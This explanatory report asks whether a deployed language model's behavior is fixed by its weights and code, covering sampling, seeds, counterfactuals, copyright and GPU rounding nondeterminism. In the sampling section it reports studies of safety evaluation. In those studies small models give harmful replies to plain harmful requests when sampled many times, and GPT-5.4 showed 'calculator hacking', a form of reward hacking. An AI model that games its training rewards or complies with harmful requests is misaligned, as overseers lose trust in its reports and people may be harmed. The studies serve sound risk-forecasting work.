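# Whether a deployed AI system's behavior is fixed by its weights and code

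## What does it mean to say that behavior is fixed by weights and code?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, and a program uses them to predict what comes next in a given text. Companies build products such as ChatGPT and Claude around these models. Because the weights stop changing when training ends, and the program only does arithmetic, many people conclude that everything such a product will ever do is already settled, even if it is hard to work out. The determinacy premise is the claim that the weights and code of a deployed AI system fix its behavior. "Code" means the program that runs the weights, including its settings, at a given time.

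### How a language model produces text

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Software splits the prompt into tokens, converts them to numbers, and sends those numbers through the network once, layer by layer. Engineers call this a forward pass. Each artificial neuron multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum. The network outputs one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

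A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has logit zᵢ, its probability is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. For example, if the only possible next tokens after "Harry" were "Potter" with a logit of 5 and "Truman" with a logit of 3, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12.

*The Shape of Math To Come* (2025) points out that the model's output is a probability distribution over all possible next tokens, rather than a single next word. A separate rule, the decoding procedure, picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The software then appends the chosen token to the context (the text so far) and runs the forward pass again on the longer text. This repeats until the decoding procedure picks a special token that ends the reply.

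*Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a study of copyright law, gives an example of the whole loop. Lemley and Cooper fed the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights Meta lets people download, and used greedy decoding. The top token had a very high probability at each step, and the output continued with verbatim text from the first Harry Potter novel.

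All of this describes the model, meaning the weights and the mathematical operations that use them. People, however, use a deployed system. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, describes a product as a fixed-weight model wrapped in standing instructions, safety filters, connections to tools and external memory. The surrounding software assembles the user's messages, retrieved documents and tool results into the context. It may also execute part of the model's output as a command and put the result into the next context.

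The software around a model affects its behavior a good deal. Lin reports that adding retrieved material to the prompt improved GPT-4's accuracy on FreshQA, a test of factual accuracy, by between 32.6 and 49.0 percent without changing the model. Lin also discusses DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that tends to avoid politically sensitive topics because of its training. The official app adds server-side filters that interrupt or overwrite replies about, for instance, the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Someone who downloads the weights and runs them at home gets the trained avoidance but not the filters.

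The phrase "its weights" can be ambiguous. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses the philosopher David Chalmers's distinctions between a model, a particular piece of hardware running it, the model as it runs on one conversation, and the thread of a conversation that several such runs carry on in turn. Chalmers wants to know which of these could be an individual with a mind. The distinctions matter for the determinacy premise because one conversation can pass through several machines, and a provider can route one message to a standard model and the next to a reasoning model. "Its weights" then has to cover the weights of every model the system might call on, and the routing rule has to count as code.

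### The premise and its appeal

*On the Limits of Hierarchically Embedded Logic in Classical Neural Networks* (2025) states the premise bluntly: "once you know the wiring and weights, the net can't do anything else." Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, is more careful. He writes that, in theory, a trained network with fixed weights produces the same output for a given input, and its indeterminism is only apparent. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) expresses the same idea mathematically, describing a trained model with fixed weights as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability for each possible next token. The function is "total", meaning it has a value for every permitted sequence, and "computable", meaning a mechanical procedure can find that value. With greedy decoding, the text is deterministic too, and the model amounts to a lookup table.

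There is a good case that weights and code fix a model's behavior. The model computes sums of products, and each sum has one value. The weights are a file that can be copied exactly, so a thousand servers can hold the same model. Lemley and Cooper also got the same Harry Potter text from the same prompt on the different hardware they tried. But that case favors repeatability, because a token that scores far above the others will stay ahead under almost any small disturbance. Lemley and Cooper warn that numerical precision and other details of a run can change which token scores highest.

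The careful statements also include the phrase "for a given input", which the blunt one lacks. The formal statement in *On the Limits of Hierarchically Embedded Logic* does include it. Dropping the phrase turns "same input, same output" into "nothing else can happen", a much stronger claim. Lemley and Cooper also specify that the weights are fixed as of the moment of use, since a developer can always train the model further.

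### Turing's wheel

The need for an input was already plain in 1950. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, classed digital computers among the "discrete-state machines", which jump from one definite state to another. His example is a wheel that clicks round by 120 degrees once a second, so that it has three positions, q1, q2 and q3. Someone outside the machine can stop the wheel with a lever. A lamp lights only when the wheel is at q3. This table gives the next position:

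| Lever | Wheel at q1 | Wheel at q2 | Wheel at q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| i0 (wheel free) | q2 | q3 | q1 |
| i1 (wheel stopped) | q1 | q2 | q3 |

If the wheel starts at q1 and the lever stays at i0 for two seconds, the wheel moves to q2, then to q3, and the lamp comes on. If the lever is instead moved to i1 after the first second, the wheel stays at q2 and the lamp stays dark. The two runs have the same table and the same starting position, but they end differently because someone outside the machine moved the lever in the second run.

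Turing writes that all future states seem predictable from the table together with "the initial state of the machine and the input signals". He compares this idea with the view of Laplace, the French mathematician, that the complete state of the universe at one moment would allow a prediction of every later one. Turing considers prediction more feasible for his machines, because small errors do not grow in them as they do in the universe at large.

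Turing also says of discrete-state machines that "strictly speaking there are no such machines," because everything really moves continuously. A light switch passes through positions between on and off, and he calls it a convenient fiction to ignore them. The wheel's determinism is therefore first a property of the table that describes it, and it takes a further argument to show that a physical machine behaves as the table describes.

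The wheel example applies quite directly to language models. In *Computability of Agentic Systems*, Viriyasuthee (2026) proves that a language model with a finite context and deterministic output is equivalent to a finite-state machine, the modern name for a device like the wheel. At each step, the model's latest token and any new input from users or tools enter the context. The context corresponds to the wheel's position, and the input from users and tools corresponds to the lever. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption of deterministic output. Their table lists, for every possible context, the probability of each possible next context.

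### Fixed is not the same as predictable

A table can be fixed even if nobody can write it all down. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model with a vocabulary of just 0 and 1 and a context of up to three tokens. They ran it on all 14 possible sequences of up to three digits to get the complete 14-by-14 table. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, they put the number of non-zero entries at about 10^9632. The large table is as fixed as the small one, and anyone with the weights can compute a single row by running the model on one context, but computing every row is infeasible. The same problem existed in 1950, when the Manchester computer had, by Turing's count, about 10^50,000 possible states, far more than GPT-3 has contexts.

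Whether behavior is predictable depends on who is predicting and what they can see. *The Epistemology of Nondeterminism* (2018) considers a program that displays a 0 or a 1 "at random". The full state of the machine may include a seed, a stored number that determines which digit will appear, but a user who cannot see the seed cannot know the digit in advance. Behavior can also be predictable without being fixed. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) mentions that his friends can predict what he will order in a restaurant because he avoids alcohol, though in his view he could still choose otherwise. Similarly, a token with a probability of 0.999 can be predicted with confidence, but sampling will occasionally produce a different one.

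Havlík makes a related distinction between determinism and traceability. In Havlík's view, conventional programs and neural networks are both deterministic in their input and output, but they differ in whether people can trace how they work. One can follow a conventional program rule by rule and check what it will do. A network that recognizes cats contains no such rules, and nobody can verify beforehand, by inspecting it, that it will recognize the next picture.

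A general belief in determinism doesn't support the determinacy premise, and giving up that belief wouldn't refute it. If Laplace was right, the state of the world this morning settles everything that happens this afternoon, including what a user will type and therefore what the system will answer. But the weights are a minute part of that state, so they might not settle the answer by themselves. If physics is instead full of chance, a chip might still carry out its multiplications the same way every time, because its designers built it to tolerate small fluctuations.

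### Open relative to a specification

List offers a more useful notion of possibility, in which what is possible depends on the state one specifies. Given the exact state of every logic gate in a deterministic computer, only one continuation is possible, but given a coarser description, several may be. List uses this to argue that AI systems could have free will. Critics can reject that conclusion and still accept his notion of possibility, which does not depend on it.

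A specification is a list of facts held fixed, such as the weights, the code and the prompt. It settles the behavior if every situation that fits it has the same behavior. Otherwise, the behavior is open relative to that specification. In the "Harry" example, with the code held constant and the arithmetic exact, the program draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks "Potter" if the number is below 0.88. A seed, the number that starts a pseudorandom generator, determines the draw. For example, seed 1 might yield 0.35 and seed 2 might yield 0.93.

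- Given only the weights, the next token is open: with the prompt "Harry", seed 1 leads to "Potter" and seed 2 to "Truman".
- Given the weights, the prompt "Harry" and seed 1, the next token is settled: it is "Potter" every time.

The output "Potter" is open under one description and settled under the other, although the machine is the same in both cases. Openness in this sense doesn't depend on what anyone knows. An engineer who can see the seed knows which token is coming, but that token is still open relative to the weights alone. Adding facts to a specification can settle an open output but can never reopen a settled one, because each added fact only rules out situations.

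One may object that this makes openness cheap, since almost anything is open relative to a short enough list. That is true, and it is also what gives the determinacy premise its content. The premise names a short list and asserts that the list is enough. To test it, write the result as a function:

output = F(weights, code, prompt, further arguments)

The candidates for further arguments are these:

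- the seed, or some other source of randomness
- the chip, and the kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation on it
- the batch, meaning the group of requests that a server processes together
- physical faults in the hardware
- the results that tools return
- what other people and other AI systems do during the exchange
- memories stored in earlier sessions
- later changes to the weights

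If changing one of these changes the output while the weights, code and prompt stay the same, then those three don't fix the output. A function of eleven arguments has a definite value only once all eleven have values, so the fact that F is a mathematical function is not enough to support the premise.

The word "output" is also ambiguous, because behavior may be fixed at three levels, including the exact text and the probability distribution over texts. The distribution gives each possible reply to a prompt a probability, calculated by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens. When Lemley and Cooper call a trained model fixed, they mean that it defines a fixed distribution, and they attribute the variation between runs to the decoding procedure. Even when the distribution is fixed, the text can vary if more than one reply has a nonzero probability.

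The remaining level is the policy, the rule that gives an agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, for every possible history so far. The term suits systems that act as well as talk, and Lin notes that next-token prediction inside a tool-using loop can implement a policy over actions. A history includes what users and tools have contributed, so a fixed policy does not by itself fix how a conversation will go, or even how probable each course of it is. Turing's table is a policy. It covers every combination of wheel position and lever, including combinations that never occur, and it stays the same whatever the person at the lever does. The table therefore fixes the wheel's behavior at the level of policy, but it does not fix when the lamp will light, because that also depends on how the person moves the lever.

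## Does random sampling leave a model's behavior open?

A chatbot asked the same question twice usually gives two different replies, mainly because it samples tokens at random. Whether this leaves its behavior open depends on where the random numbers come from, and on whether "behavior" means the text it produces or the probability of each possible text.

### From scores to a draw

Sampling software usually has a temperature setting, written T. The software divides every logit by T before turning the logits into probabilities:

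pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose only three tokens are possible, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At a temperature of 0.5, the logits double to 4, 2 and 0, and the same calculation raises the top token's probability to 0.87.

| Temperature | Logit 2 | Logit 1 | Logit 0 |
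|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

As the temperature T approaches zero, the most likely token gets almost all of the probability, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature zero". At any temperature above zero, the formula gives every token a nonzero probability.

Many systems therefore remove the unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps tokens in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds p. In the example at temperature 1, either k = 2 or p = 0.9 removes the third token and leaves the other two with probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. These settings are part of the code, and they make some replies impossible. When two or more tokens remain, the system still chooses among them at random.

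### Seeds, dice and the digits of pi

Ordinary program code is deterministic, so the random numbers for sampling usually come from a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a starting value, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The same seed always gives the same sequence.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) writes the next token as f(D, U), where D is the list of probabilities that the model computes and U is the noise that the sampler uses. One choice of f is the Gumbel-max trick, which *Gumbel Machine* (2026) also uses. The sampler draws a separate noise value for each token from a Gumbel distribution, adds it to the token's logit, and picks the token with the highest total. If the noise values for the three tokens above were 0.2, 1.6 and −0.3, the totals would be 2.2, 2.6 and −0.3, and the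 second token would win. Over many draws, each token wins in proportion to its probability, but in any single draw the logits and the noise together determine the winner.

Once someone records the noise, nothing random remains. Chatzi and colleagues save the generator's state at each token, which takes a handful of integers, and regenerate the noise from it instead of storing the noise itself. Logging the seed makes the draw a function again, with the seed as one more argument. A developer could also write a single seed into the settings and reset the generator to it for every request. The seed would then be part of the code, and sampling would no longer count against the determinacy premise.

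If the developer doesn't set the seed, it has to come from somewhere else, such as the clock or a circuit that measures electrical noise. In 1950 Turing described a "digital computer with a random element". One of its instructions might be to throw a die and put the result into a numbered place in its store. Turing added that an observer cannot normally tell whether a machine has a random element, because a machine that bases its choices on the digits of pi behaves in a similar way. Only the pi machine's program settles every choice it will make, yet the two machines' choices could look equally irregular. Variation between a chatbot's replies is therefore no evidence that they depend on physical chance.

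Where the number comes from decides what kind of uncertainty a user has:

- When the seed already sits in the machine's memory, the full state of the machine settles the next token, and the user is merely ignorant of it.
- When the seed comes from a die or from the jitter of warm electronics, and physics at that scale is deterministic, the state of the surroundings settles it. The uncertainty is still ignorance, though of facts that nobody could realistically collect.
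- When the seed comes from a quantum measurement, and quantum mechanics is as indeterministic as it appears to be, nothing anywhere settled the number beforehand. The openness is physical.

A system can also use physical noise to seed a pseudorandom generator, in which case physical chance enters once and every later draw follows from the seed. In all of these cases, the weights, code and prompt don't determine the token, so the premise is false as a claim about exact text. Physical chance matters for the stronger claim that something had settled the text in advance.

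### The reply that the odds are fixed

Someone who thinks a model's weights and code fix its behavior can accept that they don't determine which reply a user gets. They can argue that the weights still fix how probable each reply is for any given prompt and settings, much as the way a die is loaded fixes the odds of each roll.

It is a good reply, and simple arithmetic shows how far it goes. Suppose a model gives some harmful response to a certain prompt with probability p, and people send that prompt n times. If the draws are independent, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For p equal to one in a million:

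| Times asked | Expected number of harmful responses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A tester who tries the prompt 1,000 times will almost certainly not see the bad response, but a company that serves the prompt ten million times will almost certainly produce it, even though the weights and the distribution are the same. If the tester reports that the model "doesn't do that", the claim is true of the 1,000 trials but false of the distribution.

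The distribution is also a good guide to the total. In ten million trials, the number of harmful responses has about a 96 percent chance of falling between 4 and 16. A regulator who wants to know how often something happens may need no more than that. But no one can work out from the distribution which of the ten million people will get a harmful response, so the behavior remains open at the level of the single conversations that users have.

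### What repeated sampling finds

The one-in-a-million response is an invented example, but researchers have measured how much real models' answers vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful requests to four models with between 7 and 12 billion weights. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Another language model classified each answer as a refusal, compliance or partial compliance. For 18 to 28 percent of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all get the same classification.

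That headline figure combines the effects of changing the seed and changing the temperature, which is a setting and so part of the code. A cleaner comparison changes only the seed. At temperature 1, the verdict changed for 12.6 percent of requests with Google's Gemma 3 12B and for 23.6 percent with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature zero (greedy decoding), the figures were 4.9 and 5.1 percent, which Larsen attributes to inconsistent judging and hardware arithmetic. (*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) also reports that only 12 to 58 percent of greedy responses were identical on a second run.) Verdicts were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text, while the 15 prompts about self-harm got almost the same verdict every time.

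Five seeds can only reveal fairly common alternatives. If a model complies with a request in one draw out of a hundred, five draws will catch it about 5 percent of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) took 313 harmful requests, worded plainly and without tricks to get around safety training. They drew 10,000 replies to each request at temperature 1, plus one greedy reply. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

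| Model | One greedy reply | 10,000 sampled replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

An automatic judge labeled these replies too. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, those errors alone would produce a flag for about 63 percent of requests over 10,000 tries at each request. The low figure for Olmo suggests that this judge does better than that, though it may make more mistakes with some models than with others. All five models are also small and well behind the leading models of 2026, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to current products. But with current products too, a single greedy reply can miss most of what a model will say if enough people ask.

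The same work supports the defender in one respect, because it treats the probability of a rare reply as a measurable property of the weights. Anyone with the weights can compute the probability of one exact text token by token. To estimate the probability of a whole class of texts, such as all harmful replies, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that harmful replies become common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration. A harmful reply that the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to give as the original counts as a thousandth of a reply. They can estimate a probability of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples.

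But each of these probabilities applies to a single prompt. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewordings of a request could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude, so what happens in a deployment depends on which wordings people use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, express the risk of at least one harmful reply to n different prompts as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), where each prompt has its own probability. The weights and settings determine p for every possible prompt, but not which prompts users send. Much of the risk comes from the few prompts with the highest p, so Jones and colleagues estimate how the highest values grow as the number of prompts increases. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk for 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. These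 forecasts assume that the 900 prompts came from the same population as the 90,000, which depends on the users rather than the model.

OpenAI has tried this kind of forecasting on real traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They measured how often 20 kinds of misbehavior occurred in these replies and compared the rates with those after release. Across 60 such comparisons, the predicted and actual rates correlated strongly, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the training rewards). The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2.

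They traced most of their largest errors by having GPT-5.4 answer its own real traffic again inside the test setup. The rates still differed from those in the live product, even with the same model and conversations. The differences came from the surroundings, including tools that the test setup imitated poorly. So the odds don't depend on the weights alone either. A defender has to say that the weights fix the distribution given the prompt, the settings and everything else that reaches the context, which is true but much weaker than the original claim. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) points out that such simulations also measure events less well the rarer they are, and a one-in-a-million response would probably not appear at all in 100,000 simulated turns.

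### What would the model have said?

An engineer might say of a model that never received a particular dangerous request, "If someone had asked, it would have refused." Philosophers call such statements counterfactuals. On the usual account, which Hájek sets out and disputes in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, the statement is true if the model refuses in the possible situations where someone does ask and everything else is as close as possible to what actually happened.

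This account has trouble with chance events. Suppose a fair coin is never tossed, and that tossing it would be a truly random process. The situations in which it lands heads seem just as similar to the actual one as those in which it lands tails. David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, who developed the account, disagreed about such ties, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Debates over Counterfactual Principles* explains. Lewis allowed ties, so on his view it is false that the coin would have landed heads if tossed and also false that it would have landed tails, though it might have done either. Stalnaker rejected ties and held that one of the two statements must be true, but that it is indeterminate which one, because nothing in the world determines which.

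One argument for Stalnaker's side appeals to ordinary judgments of probability. Most people say there is a 50 percent chance that the coin would have landed heads and a 50 percent chance that it would have landed tails. These two claims can't both be true, so the chance that one of them is true is 100 percent, which is hard to explain if both are false.

Hájek's *Most Counterfactuals are False* takes the opposite side. According to Hájek, anyone who thinks there is a fact about how the coin would have landed misunderstands chance, even when one outcome is far more likely than the other. The argument uses a coin that lands heads with probability 0.999999, but it works equally well for a model that refuses a request with that probability. Suppose that whatever is very probable is what would happen. Then if someone asked the model 100 million times, it would refuse the first time, the second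 time, and so on to the last, which means it would refuse every time. But the probability of that is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so by the same rule it would not refuse every time. Hájek rejects the rule because it leads to this contradiction.

Hájek allows that such statements can be reasonable to say even if they are false. The engineer's "it would have refused" does little harm as shorthand for "it would very probably have refused". It misleads when someone combines millions of such statements and concludes that the model never complies.

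Other philosophers hold that these facts exist. In the view that Hájek criticizes in *Contra counterfactism*, there is an exact number of heads a coin would have shown if tossed 1,000 times. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, proposes that basic, unobservable facts of this kind make ordinary counterfactuals true. Such facts would give the engineer's statement a definite truth value, but they wouldn't support the determinacy premise, because two worlds with identical weights and code could differ in them.

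With a pseudorandom generator, the next number is already settled, so there can be a fact about how the model would have answered a question at noon. The weights don't contain that fact. Chatzi and colleagues show that different sampling mechanisms can match the same distribution and still produce different outcomes in a hypothetical case. In the earlier "Harry" example, the program picks "Potter" when the random number is below 0.88. Another program could pick "Truman" below 0.12 and "Potter" otherwise. Both produce "Potter" 88 percent of the time, but if the next random number is 0.93, the first would have written "Truman" and the second "Potter". To tell which word would have appeared, someone who knows the weights and the distribution must also know the sampler and the number.

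### Copies that appear once in a thousand tries

Copyright courts face a practical version of this problem. Under United States law, a copy must be "fixed" in a material object stably enough that people can perceive or reproduce the work from it. If a model's weights contain a copy of a book, every duplicate of the weights may infringe, even if nobody prompts the model. Lemley and Cooper ask how this rule applies when the same prompt yields the book only some of the time.

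Whether Lemley and Cooper see a copy in the model depends on the book. Llama 3.1 70B's deterministic output included a near-exact copy of the whole first Harry Potter novel, and they expect a court to find a copy in that model. Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim* was also in Llama's training data, but they never managed to extract it, so they see no copy in any meaningful legal sense. The difficult cases are works that a model produces only about once in 1,000 tries, for which they tentatively conclude that there is probably no copy. They compare the model to an enormous decision tree, with a branch for every possible next token. If the branch that spells out the book counts as stored, so do all the others, and a model that fits in one data center would "store" more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. They also liken what such a model holds to ingredients rather than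 a finished product.

Lemley and Cooper also recognize that the branches should not all be treated alike. A passage with a probability of one in 1,000 may be far more probable than any single alternative, each of which might have a probability of one in 100 million. For comparable books that appeared after training, which a model cannot have memorized, the probabilities of the true text ran from about 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶. One in 1,000 is therefore strong evidence that the model has memorized the passage. How often the model produces the passage also depends on the decoding procedure. Beam search is a deterministic method that follows several promising continuations at once and looks for the most probable overall sequence. With the same weights and prompt, it may return the passage every time, whereas ordinary sampling returns it about once in 1,000 tries.

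European courts have split. In November 2025 a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, a ruling now under appeal, while an English court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures in its training data. The two courts considered different models and evidence, and American courts have not yet ruled on the point. Knowing that the weights are fixed would not help a judge decide, because they are equally fixed for Harry Potter and for *Sandman Slim*. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to consider how easily someone can extract the text, which depends on the prompt, the decoding procedure and the number of tries.

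## Why can the same prompt give different answers when sampling is switched off?

Even with greedy decoding, which involves no random draw, the same weights and prompt often don't produce the same text every time. Computers round their numbers, and the effect of the rounding depends on the order in which a chip adds them.

Users of several leading commercial models can't switch sampling off by setting the temperature to zero. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both returned an error when sent this setting. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) found that newer OpenAI and Anthropic models also reject it, while Google's Gemini models accept it but ignore it. The measurements below therefore come from models whose weights anyone can download.

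### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most non-whole numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and a separate exponent for the size. Horace He's article *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, illustrates this with three decimal digits. 3450 becomes 3.45 × 10³, and 0.486 becomes 4.86 × 10⁻¹. The exact sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which needs five digits, so the computer stores 1250 and drops the remaining 3.4.

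Each addition can lose digits to rounding, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose we add 1000, 4 and 4, again keeping three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1000 gives 1004, which rounds to 1000, and adding the other 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 is 1008, which rounds to 1010.

Ordinary computers, which keep about 16 digits, behave in the same way with more extreme numbers. In the following sums, 1e20 means 10²⁰:

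- (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0
- 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Floating-point addition is not associative, which means that the way the numbers are grouped can change the total. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 as 0, because 0.1 is too small to change any of the digits it keeps for 1e20. It evaluates 0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) as 0.1, because the two huge numbers cancel before 0.1 is added. Horace He shuffled a list of eight numbers 10,000 times and added them up in each order. The exact total is zero, but the computer produced 102 different totals, all within 10⁻¹⁶ of it.

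The chipmaker NVIDIA explains in a white paper that an international standard, IEEE 754, fixes the result of each addition for a given number format and rounding rule. A program that adds four products in sequence, as ((p₁ + p₂) + p₃) + p₄, gets the same answer on every machine that follows the standard, and so does a program that adds them in pairs, as (p₁ + p₂) + (p₃ + p₄). But the two programs may give different answers, even though neither involves chance.

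Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that holds between two and three decimal digits, so the three-digit examples are fairly realistic. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. Just above 1, bfloat16 numbers go up in steps of about 0.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 comes first, the total rounds back to 1 after each small number is added. The 32-bit format, float32, gives the same answer in both orders.

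### From a busy server to a different word

Most large language models run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips with many cores that calculate in parallel. A GPU does more work per second when it handles many requests together, so a server groups waiting requests into a batch. The batch is large when traffic is heavy and may contain a single request when it is light. It also changes during a reply as other people's requests arrive and finish.

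The size of the batch affects how a kernel adds. Multiplying by a matrix of weights means calculating many long sums. A large batch has enough sums to occupy every core, so each core can do whole sums. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel may split each sum into parts, give the parts to different cores and add up the partial results. For example, instead of one core adding 1,000 numbers, four cores might add 250 each. This is faster when the batch is small, but it groups the additions differently. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of GPU kernels written by language models, gives an example that uses the batch size directly to calculate the number of parts.

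Even the way a server divides up one long prompt can affect the answer. He's example concerns attention, the operation by which a model draws on earlier tokens. Suppose the kernel processes tokens in blocks of 32. If it handles 128 tokens together, it needs four blocks. If the server has already processed 80 of them and the kernel treats the other 48 separately, it needs three blocks for the 80 and two for the 48, so the same sum is grouped differently.

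He demonstrates the effect of batch size with one matrix multiplication. The program multiplies a single row of numbers by a matrix, then multiplies 2,048 rows, including the original, by the same matrix. Mathematically, the other 2,047 rows shouldn't affect the original row's result, but the two results for that row differ by up to 1,669, in sums whose individual terms run as high as a million. He chose numbers that largely cancel, which exaggerates the difference, but the difference is exactly the same each time the program runs on the same chip and software.

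In a language model, such differences pass through the layers and change the logits slightly. Usually that has no effect on the text, because the best token is well ahead. The exception is a near tie. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, write the condition in terms of the logit gap, the lead of the top token over the runner-up. Let g be the gap when the server processes the request alone, and let δ, the perturbation, be the change in that gap when it processes the request in a batch. The top token changes if

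g + δ < 0

Suppose g is 0.0625 and δ is −0.125. The sum is −0.0625, which is below zero, so the runner-up wins. These logits would produce that result:

| | Token A | Token B | A's lead over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 12.0625 | 12 | 0.0625 |
| Request in a batch | 12 | 12.0625 | −0.0625 |

Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so each logit in the table has moved by the smallest step the format allows. If token A had started 0.25 ahead, the same changes would have left it 0.125 ahead, and the text would not have changed. A change in the top token caused only by rounding is called a token flip. If A and B were the only candidates, their probabilities would be about 0.52 and 0.48, so the flip replaces one token with another that was almost as probable. Every later token depends on the new one, so a difference in the last digit can lead to a different answer.

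### Why thread timing is the wrong explanation

Many engineers and researchers instead attribute this variation to the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish when running at the same time. If each core adds its partial result to a shared total as soon as it is done, an operation called an atomic add, the order of addition depends on which core finishes first. The result could then change from one run to the next, even with identical inputs. Yuan and colleagues say the order depends on thread scheduling, and He quotes their passage as a typical statement of this view.

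He's objection to the timing theory begins with a test that multiplies the same two 2,048 by 2,048 matrices of bfloat16 numbers 1,000 times on a GPU. All 1,000 results are identical to the last bit, although under the theory they should vary, because the cores run in parallel and the numbers are floating-point. The results match because the kernels in a language model's forward pass normally have no atomic adds. These kernels combine partial results in an order the programmer set in advance, so a slow thread (a single stream of instructions) delays the answer but doesn't change it. A 2026 NVIDIA article for programmers describes such a scheme, in which each thread adds its own numbers, small groups of threads combine their totals, larger groups combine those, and a separate kernel adds up what remains.

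Timing can change the result where kernels do use atomic adds. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) compared two ways of combining the parts of a divided sum, using six matrix shapes on three NVIDIA chips, the A100, L40S and H100. With atomic adds, 50 runs gave 50 different results in 15 of the 18 combinations of shape and chip. A fixed order gave identical results across all 50 runs for every combination, and was 4.2 percent faster at the median. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, agree with He that the kernels in the forward pass contain no atomic adds of this kind, while *God Does Not Play Dice* calls them uncommon.

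A forward pass is therefore run-to-run deterministic: if the same server processes the same batch twice, it gets the same numbers. But the forward pass lacks batch invariance, so a request's result can depend on the other requests in its batch. He points out that the server is deterministic, because the same set of requests always produces the same outputs, but is nondeterministic for each user, who supplies only one of those requests. The number of other requests varies with the traffic, and the user can neither see nor control it.

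This does not mean that text leaks from one conversation into another. Gond and colleagues note that most kernels add numbers in the same order for every batch of the same shape, whatever the numbers are. Replacing a stranger's question about tax law with an equally long one about cooking would normally leave the arithmetic for everyone else unchanged. Some operations that combine results across several chips are less consistent, and for these a request's position in the batch can matter too. Horace He expects batch effects on ordinary processors and Google's TPU chips as well as on GPUs.

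### One prompt, 1,000 times

He tested the explanation on a complete model, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, running on GPUs the article doesn't name. He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, and the model wrote 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times.

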